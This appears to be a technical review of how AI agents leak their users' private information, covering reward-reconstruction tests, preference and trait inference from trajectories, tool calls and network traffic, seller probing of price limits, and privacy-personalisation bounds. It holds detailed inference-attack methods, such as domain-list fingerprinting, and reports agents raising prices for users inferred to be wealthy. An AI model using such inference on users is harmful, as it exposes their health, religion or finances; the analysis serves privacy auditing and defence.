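Prakash and colleagues ran the most direct published test of whether private training hides a reward function. They built 24 versions of FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal. Half the grids had 25 cells and half had 100. The private training was meant to hide the reward of every cell. Some cells carried high rewards, and falling into a hole brought a low reward and sent the agent back to the start.

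They trained agents with eight combinations of learning algorithm and privacy technique:

| Learning algorithm | Where the training adds noise | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of each cell's value | Every update | 1 |
| Deep Q-network, which learns the value of each action with a neural network | The network's training steps (three variants) or the value function (one) | 4 |
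| PPO | The training steps of the policy network | 3 |

PPO here means only the learning algorithm, without a reward model fitted to comparisons. Each combination ran at nine privacy settings: budgets of 0.1, 0.105, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10, plus no privacy. Ten repeats on each grid brought the total to 17,280 runs, which took three weeks.

For each policy, the observer ran the linear programme with full knowledge of the grid. Prakash and colleagues scored the recovered rewards by three distances, computed after scaling, and by the number of cells where the reward had changed sign. If the privacy technique protected the rewards, the distances should have grown as ε shrank.

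The distances between the reconstructed and true rewards showed no trend with ε for any of the eight combinations, on small or large grids, and were similar without privacy. The algorithm mattered more than the privacy budget. By L2 distance, reconstructions from deep Q-networks were furthest from the true rewards, followed by those from PPO, and those from value iteration were closest. Some reconstructions from value iteration located a barrier in one grid and the rewarding blocks in another. Others were wrong in places, such as marking a dead end as valuable. Where an agent kept to the edges, the attack recovered little about the centre.

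Prakash and colleagues concluded that making the policy private does not make the reward function private. Chirra and colleagues cite this result as a weakness of differential privacy and instead propose policies designed to mislead the observer.

### Does the conclusion follow?

If the distances stay flat across all budgets, either the attack works well throughout and the noise protects nothing, or it works badly throughout and even a non-private policy reveals little about the rewards. To tell which, the evaluator needs to know how far a guess made without the policy would be from the true rewards. Prakash and colleagues compared the private policies only with the non-private ones. Their pictures of successful reconstructions support the first explanation for value iteration, but four selected grids can't show which explanation is right for the other seven combinations.

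The guarantee was also weaker than the test required. Prakash and colleagues treat two reward functions as neighbours if the L2 distance between them is at most 1, and differential privacy limits only how well an observer can tell neighbours apart. Suppose a goal worth 10 could be in either of two cells. The two reward functions are about 14 apart, so getting from one to the other takes 15 steps between neighbours. Ignoring δ, a budget of 0.1 then becomes 1.5, which lets an observer who starts with a 50% chance of picking the right cell be right up to 82% of the time. A budget of 1 becomes 15, which allows near-certainty. For most of the tested budgets, a policy can therefore meet its guarantee and still reveal where the goal is.

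This doesn't fully explain the results at ε = 0.1, where the guarantee would still somewhat limit what an observer could infer. There are also reasons to doubt that the noise affected the reconstructions. At ε = 0.5, the noise listed for value iteration has a standard deviation of 83, yet the reward recovered for each cell had a variance of about 10⁻¹⁹ in a sample of 20 runs, which means it differed by less than a billionth between runs. The noise may have left the best action in every cell unchanged, or the programme may have returned nearly the same answer for any policy. The paper also reports a fixed random seed, and if every repeat used it, the repeats were copies of a single run.

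The privacy budgets are uncertain. For deep Q-networks and PPO, the listed noise falls from 94,229 at ε = 0.1 to 150 at ε = 0.105. This drop looks more like a limit of the accounting software than a real difference in privacy. For value iteration, the noise appears to be set for a single update, but the algorithm makes up to 10,000 updates, so some of the stated budgets may understate the total privacy loss. All three distances also count a harmless shift in the rewards as an error, which could have hidden a real trend.

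The experiment shows that a small ε on a policy is not evidence that its reward function is hidden. It does not establish how much the attack recovered or whether better-calibrated noise would have stopped it.

A fairer test would compare each reconstruction with two others on the same grid. The first comes from the non-private policy and shows the most the attack can achieve. The second comes from a policy trained on different, randomly drawn rewards and shows what the observer can infer from the grid and the algorithm alone. If these two score the same, the attack is too weak to test privacy. For an agent that serves people, the second reconstruction can be replaced by the reward function of an average user or a reconstruction from another user's trajectories.

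To test the guarantee itself, the evaluator should take two neighbouring reward functions, train many policies on each with fresh random seeds, and ask the observer which function produced each policy. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the observer can't be right more than about 52.5% of the time. A success rate of 60% over 1,000 policies would show that the implementation violates the guarantee. This test doesn't require a measure of distance between reward functions.

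### Preferences recovered from web agents

Recent work on inferring individual preferences from agents' behaviour mostly involves showing the trajectory to a language model or a person and asking what the user wants. Much of this work aims to personalise agents rather than attack them, but the inference is the same. Nobody appears to have run the full reward reconstruction audit on an agent acting for a real individual.

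*ADAPTARENA* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with ten invented users, each with twelve preferences, such as how they travel or which brands they buy. An agent that knew the relevant preference carried out tasks for them on a shopping site, a discussion forum and a map service. Two people read 60 of the resulting trajectories, or records of the agent's actions, with the stated preferences removed. On average, they identified the preference behind 85.83% of them. A language model, which could also read the agent's recorded thoughts, summarised all of each user's trajectories, and its summaries covered 51.67% of the preferences. The two figures come from different tasks, so they don't show that people are better at this than models. Both come from behaviour designed to display a preference clearly, and real behaviour would be noisier.

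Some preferences left more distinctive traces than others. One of the most common errors was mistaking a preference about filtering products for one about sorting them. Shin and colleagues found that sorting, filtering and saving an item can produce pages that look alike and differ mainly in the button pressed. An observer who sees screenshots without clicks would also have difficulty telling these actions apart.

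*PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can infer users' preferences from a browsing history that records the time, address, page element and action at every step. The benchmark covers 100 invented users and 317 websites, and each preference recurs in five to eight sessions. Six models were given requests such as finding a book in the user's favourite genre. On single-site tasks, they applied the right preference 4% to 9% of the time without the history and 42% to 80% of the time with a memory built from it. The low scores without the history show that the models weren't just guessing common tastes. However, the benchmark excludes any session in which the preference wasn't visible, and it gives every user one stable taste of each kind.

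Privacy audits should copy a control from Shin and colleagues, who gave the agent another user's trajectories instead of the correct user's. Gemini-3-Pro's task success fell from 15.62% to 7.50%, about the same as the 7.71% it had with no history. The improvement from history therefore came from information about the correct user, not from examples of similar tasks. They deliberately swapped users with opposing preferences, which could lower scores more than data from a user with unrelated preferences, so an audit should also include randomly chosen users.

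Here too, an attack can be good at inferring a user's preferences but poor at predicting an agent's choices. The UMPeek attack by Li and colleagues recovered user information from ordinary requests to personalised agents. On one benchmark of recorded conversations, it scored about 0.80 for identifying facts about the user but only 0.27 to 0.30 for predicting the agent's behaviour on unseen tasks. On a tool-use benchmark, the scores were closer, at 0.51 to 0.58 for identifying facts and 0.44 to 0.47 for predicting behaviour. On Amazon's memory service, UMPeek predicted the agent's choices no better than a rival attack, yet scored two and a half times as high for identifying the information behind them. An audit that reports only one of these two measures can miss a leak. The agents in the benchmark tests always produced their most likely words, so removing randomness didn't protect user information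 from an observer who could vary the task.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful baseline for traits in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*. They created 1,000 synthetic users and had agents carry out 4,000 tasks with outside services, such as maps and shops. The observer saw the agent's calls to those services but not its conversation with the user, and had to infer 17 attributes, including religion and health. A language model was right 26.25% of the time with the calls and 17.97% without them, so only the difference of about 8 points is evidence of a leak.

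Even this baseline may be too weak. When the observer saw which services the agent called and in what order, but not what it asked for, accuracy was 14.53%, lower than with no trace. Extra information can't make the best possible guess worse, so the language model was not guessing as well as it could. Always choosing the most common value in the population would give a stronger baseline, as in the attribute tests by Jayaraman and Evans.

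Most of the useful evidence was in the agent's own requests. When the model saw these but not the services' replies, its accuracy was 27.71%, slightly higher than when it saw everything. It almost never recovered names, phone numbers or other identifiers, with 35 correct answers out of 16,000. Excluding these, its accuracy was about 34%. Part of this accuracy came from inferring one trait from another. Given only the attributes it had already read from the calls, right or wrong, the model filled in the missing ones with 21.78% accuracy, compared with 18.48% when it wasn't given those attributes.

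Accuracy was also higher when the observer could connect more of the agent's activity. Observers who saw only the calls to one service averaged 24.24%, while a platform that linked one person's travel, health, shopping and career tasks reached 32.77%. If an agent sends all its requests through a single gateway, the gateway's operator therefore has more to infer from than any one restaurant or shop would.

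## Testing what an agent's activity on the web reveals about its user

A broadband provider, unlike a gateway operator, usually can't read an agent's requests, but it can see which sites the agent contacts and when. Suppose Nadia asks her agent whether she could have dialysis at home. Within a few minutes the agent visits a kidney charity, two hospitals, a maker of dialysis machines and a patients' forum. It chose those sites to answer her question, so anyone with the list can work out roughly what she asked. This is leakage through service, so protecting training data won't prevent it.

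In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) measured how much the list of domains an agent visits (site names such as example.org) reveals about its user. They studied agents that split a question into parts, search the web for each part and write a report. They report that these agents visit 70 to 140 domains per request, in dense bursts that are easy to tell apart from human browsing. The upper figure may be too high for a single request, because the average of 144 comes from simulated users who each made 21 to 35 requests. One agent averaged 65 to 78 domains per question.

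### What the network observer sees

The observer in this study monitors network traffic without altering it. He reads domain names from DNS lookups, which a computer uses to find a site's address, and from the opening message of each encrypted connection, which normally names the site in plain text. He also sees the order and time of the visits and how much data each one transferred, but not search terms, full web addresses or page contents.

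Jeong and colleagues assume that the agent runs on the user's own machine. If an AI company's servers do the browsing, a local observer sees only a connection to that company. Running the agent at home keeps Nadia's question from the AI company but exposes the agent's browsing to her broadband provider. They also assume that the user has neither encrypted DNS nor a virtual private network (VPN), which sends all traffic through an intermediary. A VPN would hide the domains from Nadia's broadband provider, but the VPN's operator could see them.

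### Recovering the request

The observer can create examples for the attack without any data from his target. He runs the same kind of agent on his own questions and records the domains it visits. He then shows a language model five of these lists, each paired with its question, adds the list from Nadia's agent, and asks the model to infer her question. The attack kept most of its accuracy even without the five examples.

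Jeong and colleagues scored the guesses with OBELS (Ontology-aware Behavioral Leakage Score). GPT-4 breaks the real and the guessed question into triplets of intent, type of source and subject, such as (compare, visa process, Italy). It then grades the match from 0 to 1 on whether the two questions express the same kind of task, call for the same kind of source, concern the same subject and are similarly specific. The measure is meant to credit guesses that are worded differently from the real question but would send an agent to much the same sites. For instance, "How do work visas differ across southern Europe?" would count as a good reconstruction of a question about digital nomad visas in Italy and Spain.

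The test used 20 questions from each of three public collections. The last column is a separate GPT-4-style grade of whether the two questions amount to the same task.

| Collection | Task | Source type | Subject | Specificity | Same task overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 2014 | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.640 | 0.415 |
| FedWeb 2013 | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.540 | 0.695 | 0.305 |
| Dynamic Domain 2016 | 0.585 | 0.615 | 0.430 | 0.545 | 0.190 |

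The headline claim that the attack recovers over 73% of the functional and domain content of prompts matches the first two scores for Session 2014. The 73% is an average similarity grade, not the share of questions the observer recovered. The grading is also lenient, since GPT-4 was told to "Be generous in identifying partial matches". On the overall scale, a grade between 0.1 and 0.4 means that two questions are only loosely connected, and the averages fall in or just above that range. The observer often learns what kind of task the user is doing and where she is looking, but is less sure of the exact subject.

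The best results also came from unusually clean data. For GPT-Researcher, the agent in the table, Jeong and colleagues took the domains from the agent's own log of pages visited. For a second agent, AutoGen, they used a realistic recording that included advertisers and trackers. Even after filtering, AutoGen's scores on Session 2014 were 0.565 for task and 0.625 for source type. AutoGen may also have visited fewer informative sites, so noise may not explain the whole difference.

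Which sites the agent visited mattered much more than when it visited them. Adding times to the list of domains did not consistently help, while full web addresses raised the overall grade from 0.415 to 0.600. Replacing the agent's GPT-4 with open models made little difference.

### Inferring traits over a week

For a second attack, Jeong and colleagues took invented profiles with 32 traits each, including age, income, religion, politics and personality. They picked five traits at random for each person and had GPT-4o write requests that would reveal them, spread over seven sessions to imitate a week. A language model then received three worked examples and all the domains from one person's week, and guessed as many traits as it could. The test covered 35 people.

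Scoring depended on the trait. Single-word categories, such as sex, had to match exactly. Longer descriptions received partial credit for similar meaning, and personality ratings received it for being close on a five-point scale. The age score fell linearly from 1 to 0 as the error grew to 30 years, and the income score did the same as the error grew to $200,000. A trait counted as recovered if it scored above 0.7, so a guess of 40 for someone aged 32 would count, with a score of 0.73, as would an income guess that was off by $50,000.

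For most people, 12 to 14 of the 32 traits passed this threshold. The often-quoted figure of 19 belongs to the most exposed person.

Always guessing the most common value might do nearly as well for several of the top traits. Health insurance scored 0.98, veteran status 0.90 and household language 0.86. Most American adults have health insurance, never served in the military and speak English at home, so an observer who always gave those answers would also score highly. For age, always guessing 44 would pass the threshold for about a third of people if their ages were spread evenly between 18 and 70. Jeong and colleagues report no such baseline, so it isn't clear how many of the 12 to 14 traits the observer inferred from the traffic.

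Two of their comparisons suggest that some did. They chose the five revealed traits at random, so guessing common values should have worked equally well for the other 27. But the revealed traits typically scored above 0.7, and the others generally scored lower, though often above 0.5. Average scores also rose by 7% to 17%, depending on the type of trait, when the observer saw seven sessions instead of three. A fixed guess wouldn't improve with more traffic, although the model may also have attempted more traits when it had more domains to work from.

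The evidence is therefore strongest for traits that shape what a person asks. If Nadia asks her agent for halal restaurants near her office, the domains it visits can reveal her religion. It is less certain whether a week of unrelated requests would reveal it. An evaluator could test this with the control Shin and colleagues used, which gives the observer another person's traffic.

### Seeing fewer sites

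Hiding some of the domains barely weakened the attack until very few were left. Jeong and colleagues repeated the Session 2014 test with smaller shares of the domains and had a language model grade the agent's reports at each level.

| Domains visible | Task | Source type | Same task overall | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.415 | 8.55 |
| 40% | 0.765 | 0.700 | 0.350 | 8.50 |
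| 20% | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.300 | 8.60 |
| 10% | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.225 | 8.54 |
| 5% | 0.530 | 0.455 | 0.185 | 8.32 |
| 2% | 0.345 | 0.410 | 0.095 | 7.65 |

With an average of 70 domains per question, 2% is one or two sites. The observer still scores 0.345 and 0.410 from so few, which roughly indicates how a near-guess scores on OBELS. The full list adds about 0.4 to the task score and 0.3 to the source score.

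The table also suggests that an agent could protect its user by visiting fewer sites. The agent's reports were about as good with a tenth of the sites, so most visits exposed the user without helping her. Jeong and colleagues suggest using large general sites such as Wikipedia, or what the language model already knows, whenever a question doesn't require a distinctive source. But an agent would have to cut its visits from about 70 to 7 before the attack weakened much, and even then the task score would be 0.610. Some questions also require a distinctive site, such as that of the only clinic that offers a treatment.

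### Decoy requests

When an agent has to make a distinctive visit, it can hide it among other visits. In the other defence that Jeong and colleagues tested, a language model writes decoy requests on related topics, and the agent carries them out alongside the real one. The user gets only the report for the real request, so its quality shouldn't suffer.

With five decoys, the task score fell from 0.770 to 0.565 and the overall grade from 0.415 to 0.175. The average reduction over all six measures was 29%, the figure in the paper's abstract. Much of this came from the overall grade, and the four OBELS scores alone fell by about 23%. A single decoy had most of the effect of five, lowering the task score to 0.610. Shuffling the real and decoy domains together more thoroughly made the attack more successful, perhaps by chance, since the test had only 20 questions.

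Adding five decoys to each real request means running six requests instead of one, and Jeong and colleagues only partly measured the added delay and expense. They also scored only one guess per trace, but an observer who expects decoys could list several candidate requests and wait to see which topic returns the following week.

Decoys did less to hide traits, even when they imitated a person whose traits conflicted with the user's. Median scores fell by 24% for work-related traits, 8% for demographic traits and 4% for personality and politics, and didn't change for habits and lifestyle. These figures are uncertain because the paper gives the undefended median for demographic traits as 0.44 in one place and 0.90 in another. Jeong and colleagues conclude that only full network protection, such as a VPN or an anonymity system, is a robust safeguard.

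### When only packet sizes and times are visible

When domain names are hidden, an observer can still see the size, direction and timing of data packets. Three recent studies used such information to infer different things.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, monitored the traffic between a user and agents that run on a company's servers, which Jeong and colleagues' observer can't do. An agent that draws a diagram produces a different rhythm of traffic from one that searches the literature. Their attack, AgentPrint, identified which of 50 agents was in use with 86.7% accuracy. It then inferred the user's occupation from the agents they used, assuming that programmers use coding agents and doctors use diagnostic ones. The attack exposes which agents Nadia uses, regardless of what those agents choose for her.

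*PersonaFingerprint* (Song, Wang and Martin, 2026) tested whether network traffic reveals how someone browses. The researchers wrote 15 personas, such as a price-sensitive shopper and a cautious older user, and had a language model act out each one on ten real websites. A classifier then labeled the traffic, 1,000 packets at a time, with one of the personas or "other".

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded 3,114 agent runs so that organisations could audit agents without reading their users' content. They tried to identify which of five scenarios each run belonged to, such as answering general questions or misusing the agent for hacking. The tasks came from public benchmarks rather than from individual users.

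| Study | Inference | Correct | Correct by guessing | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Occupation group, with three guesses out of 12 | 73.9% simulated, 69.1% real | 25% if the groups are equally common | 3,306 simulated, 49 real |
| Song and colleagues | One of 15 personas, or "other" | About 84% | About 6% | None: a language model played every persona |
| Li and colleagues | One of five scenarios | 72.7% with the best of 13 methods | 33% by always naming the commonest | None |

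AgentPrint has the only result for real people. The inference was based on which agents the participants preferred, and with 49 participants the margin of error is about 13 points either way. AgentPrint's accuracy for simulated users fell to 58.9% when Zhang and colleagues included occupations in which language models are less useful. Accuracy rose as the observer saw a person use more agents.

The 84% accuracy in PersonaFingerprint is impressive for so little data, but the classifier had trained on about 5,000 windows of traffic for each persona on each site. With a tenth as many, it was right 55% of the time. When a persona was new to the classifier, it assigned about a third of the traffic to one of the 15 it knew. An observer could therefore mistake Omar for a price-sensitive shopper if the classifier had not trained on a persona like his. The 15 personas were also written descriptions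 rather than real people, so the test is weak evidence about human browsing. It is somewhat more relevant to personalised agents, which often receive their user's profile as text.

In ANT, all 13 methods correctly identified whether a run was malicious more than 90% of the time. But 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, so calling every run harmless would also have been right 90% of the time. Seven methods missed more than half of the malicious runs. The scenario result is much better than guessing, but it concerns the agent's task, and we can't conclude anything from it about anyone's preferences.

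### What the other party to a purchase sees

A shop or hotel deals with the agent directly, so it doesn't have to infer anything from packets. It may also be able to tell which agent product is visiting. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, set up a test website that distinguished six agent products from one another, from people and from ordinary crawlers with 100% accuracy. The site used the timing of requests, technical details of the connection, and how the visitor moved and clicked. This identifies the product, not the user, but a seller who knows the product can prepare for how it usually behaves.

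An agent's requests reveal its user's preferences, and a search filter can reveal more than a purchase. Nadia could have many reasons for wanting a ground-floor room, but if her agent ticks "step-free access", it tells the hotel that she requires it, even if it books nothing. A price filter of "under €200" discloses her limit before any bargaining starts.

Refusals also help a seller work out the agent's price limit. Suppose the agent sends no filter and accepts the first offer within its limit. The hotel opens at €260 and comes down by €20 after each refusal, until the agent accepts at €200. The hotel now knows that the limit is at least €200 but below €220, so it can open near the top of that range the next time Nadia travels. If the agent had accepted the hotel's first offer, the hotel would have learned only the lower bound. Sellers who can vary their questions learn even more, as the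 UMPeek attack on personalised agents showed.

### Whether an agent's choices reveal its user's means

An agent can also give away things its user never told it to act on. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested whether agents infer how wealthy their users are and choose accordingly. They created 32 personas from every combination of five two-valued attributes: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Thirteen models recommended flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes from fixed lists of 200 options. Rich and poor users made identical requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago". The measure was

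Δ = E[p | high wealth] − E[p | low wealth],

where p is the average price of the five options the agent recommended.

Eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance, compared with $92 and $122 for GPT-5.5. No instruction mentioned wealth. Some agents could look up the user's finances in a profile, but the gap also appeared when agents had only an email inbox. When they could open the whole inbox, the gap for flights averaged about a third of its size with the profile. Claude Opus 4.8's gap for flights was largest, at $248, when it could open only two emails. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that agents open the financial emails first, and that later emails dilute the financial information.

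Even when asked for the cheapest option, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. With the same request, the gap shrank to about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

These experiments measured what the agent recommended, and didn't test whether a seller could infer the user's wealth from a choice. The size of the gap allows a rough estimate. For Claude Opus 4.8, it averaged 0.85 standard deviations across the three kinds of purchase. If prices in both groups followed normal distributions with the same spread, a seller who initially thought either group equally likely would guess the right one about 66% of the time after seeing the price of one purchase, and about 91% of the time after ten independent purchases. For GPT-5.5, with a gap of 0.26, the figures would be 55% and 66%.

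A real seller would probably do worse, because he sees one purchase instead of an average over five recommendations, the user may overrule the agent, and real incomes don't fall into two groups. Poor users are also harder to identify than wealthy ones. When users expressed no preference about price, the agent's knowledge of them raised its recommendations for wealthy users by 36 percentile points but lowered those for poor users by only 2. An expensive ticket is therefore some evidence of wealth, but an ordinary one could come from a poor user or from an agent that knew nothing about its user.

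Withholding the right information largely closes the gap. When Priyanshu and colleagues blocked the financial attribute, the gaps for flights fell below $20. Blocking only employment left most of the gap and widened GPT-5.5's gap for insurance by 40%, so a user who hides her job but not her bank statements may gain nothing. A firm price cap also brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But if the agent sends that cap to the shop as a search filter, the shop learns the user's limit. The agent can avoid this by downloading the full list of offers and applying the cap itself.

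## How much personalisation has to be given up for privacy

An agent can hide its user's price limit by downloading every offer and filtering the list itself, but it eventually has to book something. Suppose Nadia's agent orders the menu without wine because she prefers it, but would have ordered the other menu for Omar. The caterer then has evidence about which kind of customer he is serving. To give him no evidence, the agent would have to order the same menu for both customers, or choose at random with the same probabilities for both, and then it wouldn't be personalising. Differential privacy makes it possible to calculate how much worse the agent's service has to be for a given limit on the evidence.

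### The bound for two types of user

Suppose half of all users want a menu without wine and the other half want one with it. The agent knows which type it is serving. Let p be the probability that it orders the wine-free menu for someone who wants it, and q the probability that it orders the same menu for someone who wants wine. Its average error rate is

error = ½ [(1 − p) + q].

If the order is ε-differentially private in the user's type, neither menu can be more than e^ε times as likely for one type as for the other. In particular,

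p ≤ e^ε · q and 1 − q ≤ e^ε · (1 − p).

Adding the two inequalities gives 2(1 − error) on the left and 2e^ε · error on the right, so

error ≥ 1/(1 + e^ε).

An agent can reach this bound by ordering the right menu with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the wrong one otherwise. The bound falls as tastes become more varied. With k equally common types, each with its own best menu, the same reasoning gives a maximum of e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1).

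| ε | Right menu at most, two types | Right menu at most, ten types |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 11% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 3 | 95% | 69% |

With two types, the limit on the agent's accuracy equals the limit on an observer's certainty. A caterer who guesses that each customer wanted the menu that was ordered is right exactly when the agent is right. In this setting, any change that makes the agent more accurate therefore makes the caterer's guesses more accurate by the same amount.

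The numbers change when one taste is more common. If 80% of users want wine, an agent that orders wine for everyone is right 80% of the time and reveals nothing about them. The best private agent's accuracy is the larger of 80% and e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so it should ignore its user's type until ε exceeds about 1.4. An agent that ignores type has high average accuracy, but Nadia and everyone else in the minority get the wrong menu every time.

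### Why the loss keeps growing

Suppose the agent serves T users in turn, the two types are equally common, and each user's type is independent of the others'. The bound applies to every order, so the expected number of errors is at least T/(1 + e^ε), or about 269 per 1,000 users at ε = 1. Learning can't reduce this number, because the derivation already assumes that the agent has complete information about what each type wants.

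Serving one person repeatedly doesn't help either. If the agent randomised once and then repeated the same order, the caterer would learn nothing more after the first order, but at ε = 1 about 27% of users would always get the wrong menu. If the agent randomised afresh each time, every user would get the right menu in about 73% of orders, but the privacy budgets would add up. A caterer who went by the majority of 21 orders would identify the user's type about 99% of the time.

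Shariff and Sheffet (2018), in *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits*, proved that the loss grows this way for a standard model of online recommendation. In each round, a user supplies a *context*, such as a search query and past purchases. The learner picks an action and receives a noisy reward. The average reward is a linear function of known features of the context and action, with unknown weights that are the same for all users. The learner's *pseudo-regret* is the expected reward it loses by not knowing those weights from the start. Every (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm with ε < ln 2 (about 0.69) and δ < 0.25 must incur a pseudo-regret of order n over n rounds.

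The proof uses two actions and two contexts. In one context, the first action has an average reward of 1 and the second −1. These values are reversed in the other context, so a mistake reduces the expected reward by 2. An adversary picks the context at random each round. A private learner must behave similarly in both contexts, so it loses at least 1/4 per round, or n/4 in total. The two-type argument gives a slightly stronger result. With δ included, the error rate is at least (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε), which makes the loss at least 1/2 per round under the theorem's conditions. The total loss also remains proportional to n for any finite ε, provided δ is below 1. The ln 2 limit on ε therefore comes from the method of proof, and the conflict between privacy and personalisation persists above it.

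The theorem assumes that the observer sees every action, including the one the learner takes for the user in question, and that privacy covers the context, which describes what that user needs. It is also a worst case, and if one action suited everyone there would be no loss. *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) examines an easier problem, in which the contexts are public and only the rewards are secret, and proves that privacy must then add a loss of at least order d/ε, where d is the number of features. An actual algorithm may lose more, but this minimum doesn't grow with the number of rounds. Hiding whether Nadia enjoyed her dinner may therefore require giving up far less personalisation than hiding what kind of dinner she needs.

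### What joint differential privacy gives up

Researchers usually avoid the linear loss by changing what the observer sees. *Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhou, 2022) explains that standard differential privacy conflicts with personalisation because it requires the actions recommended to a user to stay nearly the same when that user's own data changes. Joint differential privacy, which Vietri and colleagues adopted, drops this requirement.

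Let U be a sequence of users and U′ the same sequence with user k replaced by someone else. Let M₋ₖ(U) be everything the agent outputs except the actions it takes for user k. The agent is (ε, δ)-jointly differentially private if, for every k, every such pair of sequences and every set E of possible outputs,

P[M₋ₖ(U) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M₋ₖ(U′) ∈ E] + δ.

The definition in *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (He and Zhou, 2026) counts the agent's final policy as an output, while Zhou's covers only the actions. A developer who plans to release the policy needs the broader definition. Zhou also defines a user by the responses she would give to every possible sequence of actions, so the guarantee covers how Nadia would have reacted to menus the agent never offered her.

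Suppose an agent serves 1,000 people, including Nadia, and satisfies joint differential privacy with ε = 1 and a negligible δ. If the other 999 were 50% sure of Nadia's type and pooled everything the agent ever did for them, they could become at most 73% sure. An agent that follows a fixed rule, such as ordering a wine-free menu for anyone who asks, satisfies the definition with ε = 0, because nothing it does for other people depends on Nadia. But her order still reveals her preference to the caterer. A small ε is therefore no evidence of how much an agent reveals about a user through what it does for that user.

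Zhou's paper and He and Zhou's paper both add the condition that the user doesn't disclose the actions meant for her. Nadia can meet this condition when an app recommends articles on her own phone. But an agent that books, buys and negotiates has to send its actions to third parties, so the condition will usually fail even if she is careful. The definition also treats every user as new, so Zhou suggests applying group privacy to users who return.

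In return, the loss no longer has to grow in proportion to the number of users. *Shuffle Private Linear Contextual Bandits* (Chowdhury and Zhou, 2022) compares the bounds on total loss that algorithms can achieve under different assumptions about trust. If the number of users rises a hundredfold, the bound rises about 10-fold when users trust a central learner with their raw data, about 16-fold when they randomise their data and a trusted intermediary shuffles it, and about 32-fold when they trust nobody. Under the standard definition, the loss rises a hundredfold.

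### How little information an agent may need

The two-type bound assumes that the agent has to act on the information its user wants to hide, but an agent can often do most of its job with less information.

Krause and Horvitz (2014), in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services*, studied which attributes of a person a search engine should use. They measured the benefit of a set of attributes by how much it reduced uncertainty about which page the searcher would visit. They measured the privacy risk as the probability that an observer could use the attributes to identify the searcher, plus a penalty for how sensitive each attribute was. They expected each new attribute to add less benefit and more risk than the one before. Learning someone's gender, for instance, barely helps an observer pick out one person among a billion, but it can identify the person when only two candidates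 remain.

To see how much room this leaves, suppose a service has 1,024 users and records ten yes-or-no attributes, each of which splits the users evenly and independently of the others. Suppose also that each additional attribute brings half as much benefit as the previous one.

| Attributes shared | Share of the full benefit | Chance of identifying the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 88% | 0.8% |
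| 5 | 97% | 3% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Using volunteers' search logs and a survey of more than 1,400 people, Krause and Horvitz found "sweet spots" where a small amount of personal information brought most of the benefit. However, their main measure of risk is how easily someone can be identified. Nadia could share three attributes, remain anonymous among 128 people, and still reveal that she doesn't drink. Their theorem on rising risk also assumes that attributes are independent, but age and income, for example, are correlated.

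Language models can also personalise answers well with a small part of a person's history. *LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) created 150 synthetic users, each with about 950 app records covering 12 weeks, guided by anonymised logs from a commercial platform. It tested 19 models on 300 questions on topics such as hotel bookings and train tickets, and GPT-5.1 graded how personalised the answers were from 1 to 5. All 19 models scored higher with only the relevant records than with the full history. The table shows three of them.

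| Model | No history | Full history | Relevant records only | 30 records retrieved automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.27 | 3.83 | 4.07 | 3.15 |
| Gemini Flash | 2.25 | 3.90 | 4.02 | 3.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.13 | 2.56 | 3.12 | 2.58 |

On 58 questions that each had exactly four relevant records, the strongest models gained most from the first record and less from each one after that. Weaker models improved less regularly. Withholding most of a user's history can therefore improve the service, but only if something selects the right records. LUNAR's designers had already selected them for the third column. When a retrieval system chose the records instead, the two strongest models scored more than half a point lower than they did with the full history. The retrieval system also has to search the full history, so withholding records does little to protect the user's privacy from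 an outside provider unless that system runs on a device she controls.

### Hiding one trait while serving the rest

In *Privacy Tradeoffs in Predictive Analytics* (Ioannidis, Montanari and colleagues, 2014), the secret is a single trait, such as gender, age or political affiliation, and the service predicts how a person will rate films or other items. A person's rating of item j follows the model

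r_j = ⟨x, v_j⟩ + x₀ · b_j + noise,

where x describes her general tastes, v_j describes the item and x₀ is the private trait, coded as +1 or −1. The number b_j is half the difference between the two groups' average ratings of that item.

Because the trait enters as a separate term, a user who knows b_j can subtract that term before sending her rating. Suppose observant users give a wine bar 2 stars on average and others give it 4. If observant users are coded as +1 and others as −1, then b_j = −1. Nadia's rating of 2 becomes 2 + 1 = 3, and a typical rating of 4 from the other group becomes 4 − 1 = 3. The service can still learn about her other tastes from the adjusted ratings.

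This works only if the service discloses b_j, so Ioannidis and colleagues treat the service's disclosure as a third quantity, alongside privacy and accuracy. They point out that a service could remove the conflict by giving each user its algorithm and data to run locally, but that few companies would agree to this. On three datasets, their method kept the AUROC of a wide range of attacks below 0.55 and made rating predictions only 2% to 5% less accurate. Earlier attacks on unprotected ratings had inferred gender or age with 65% to 86% accuracy.

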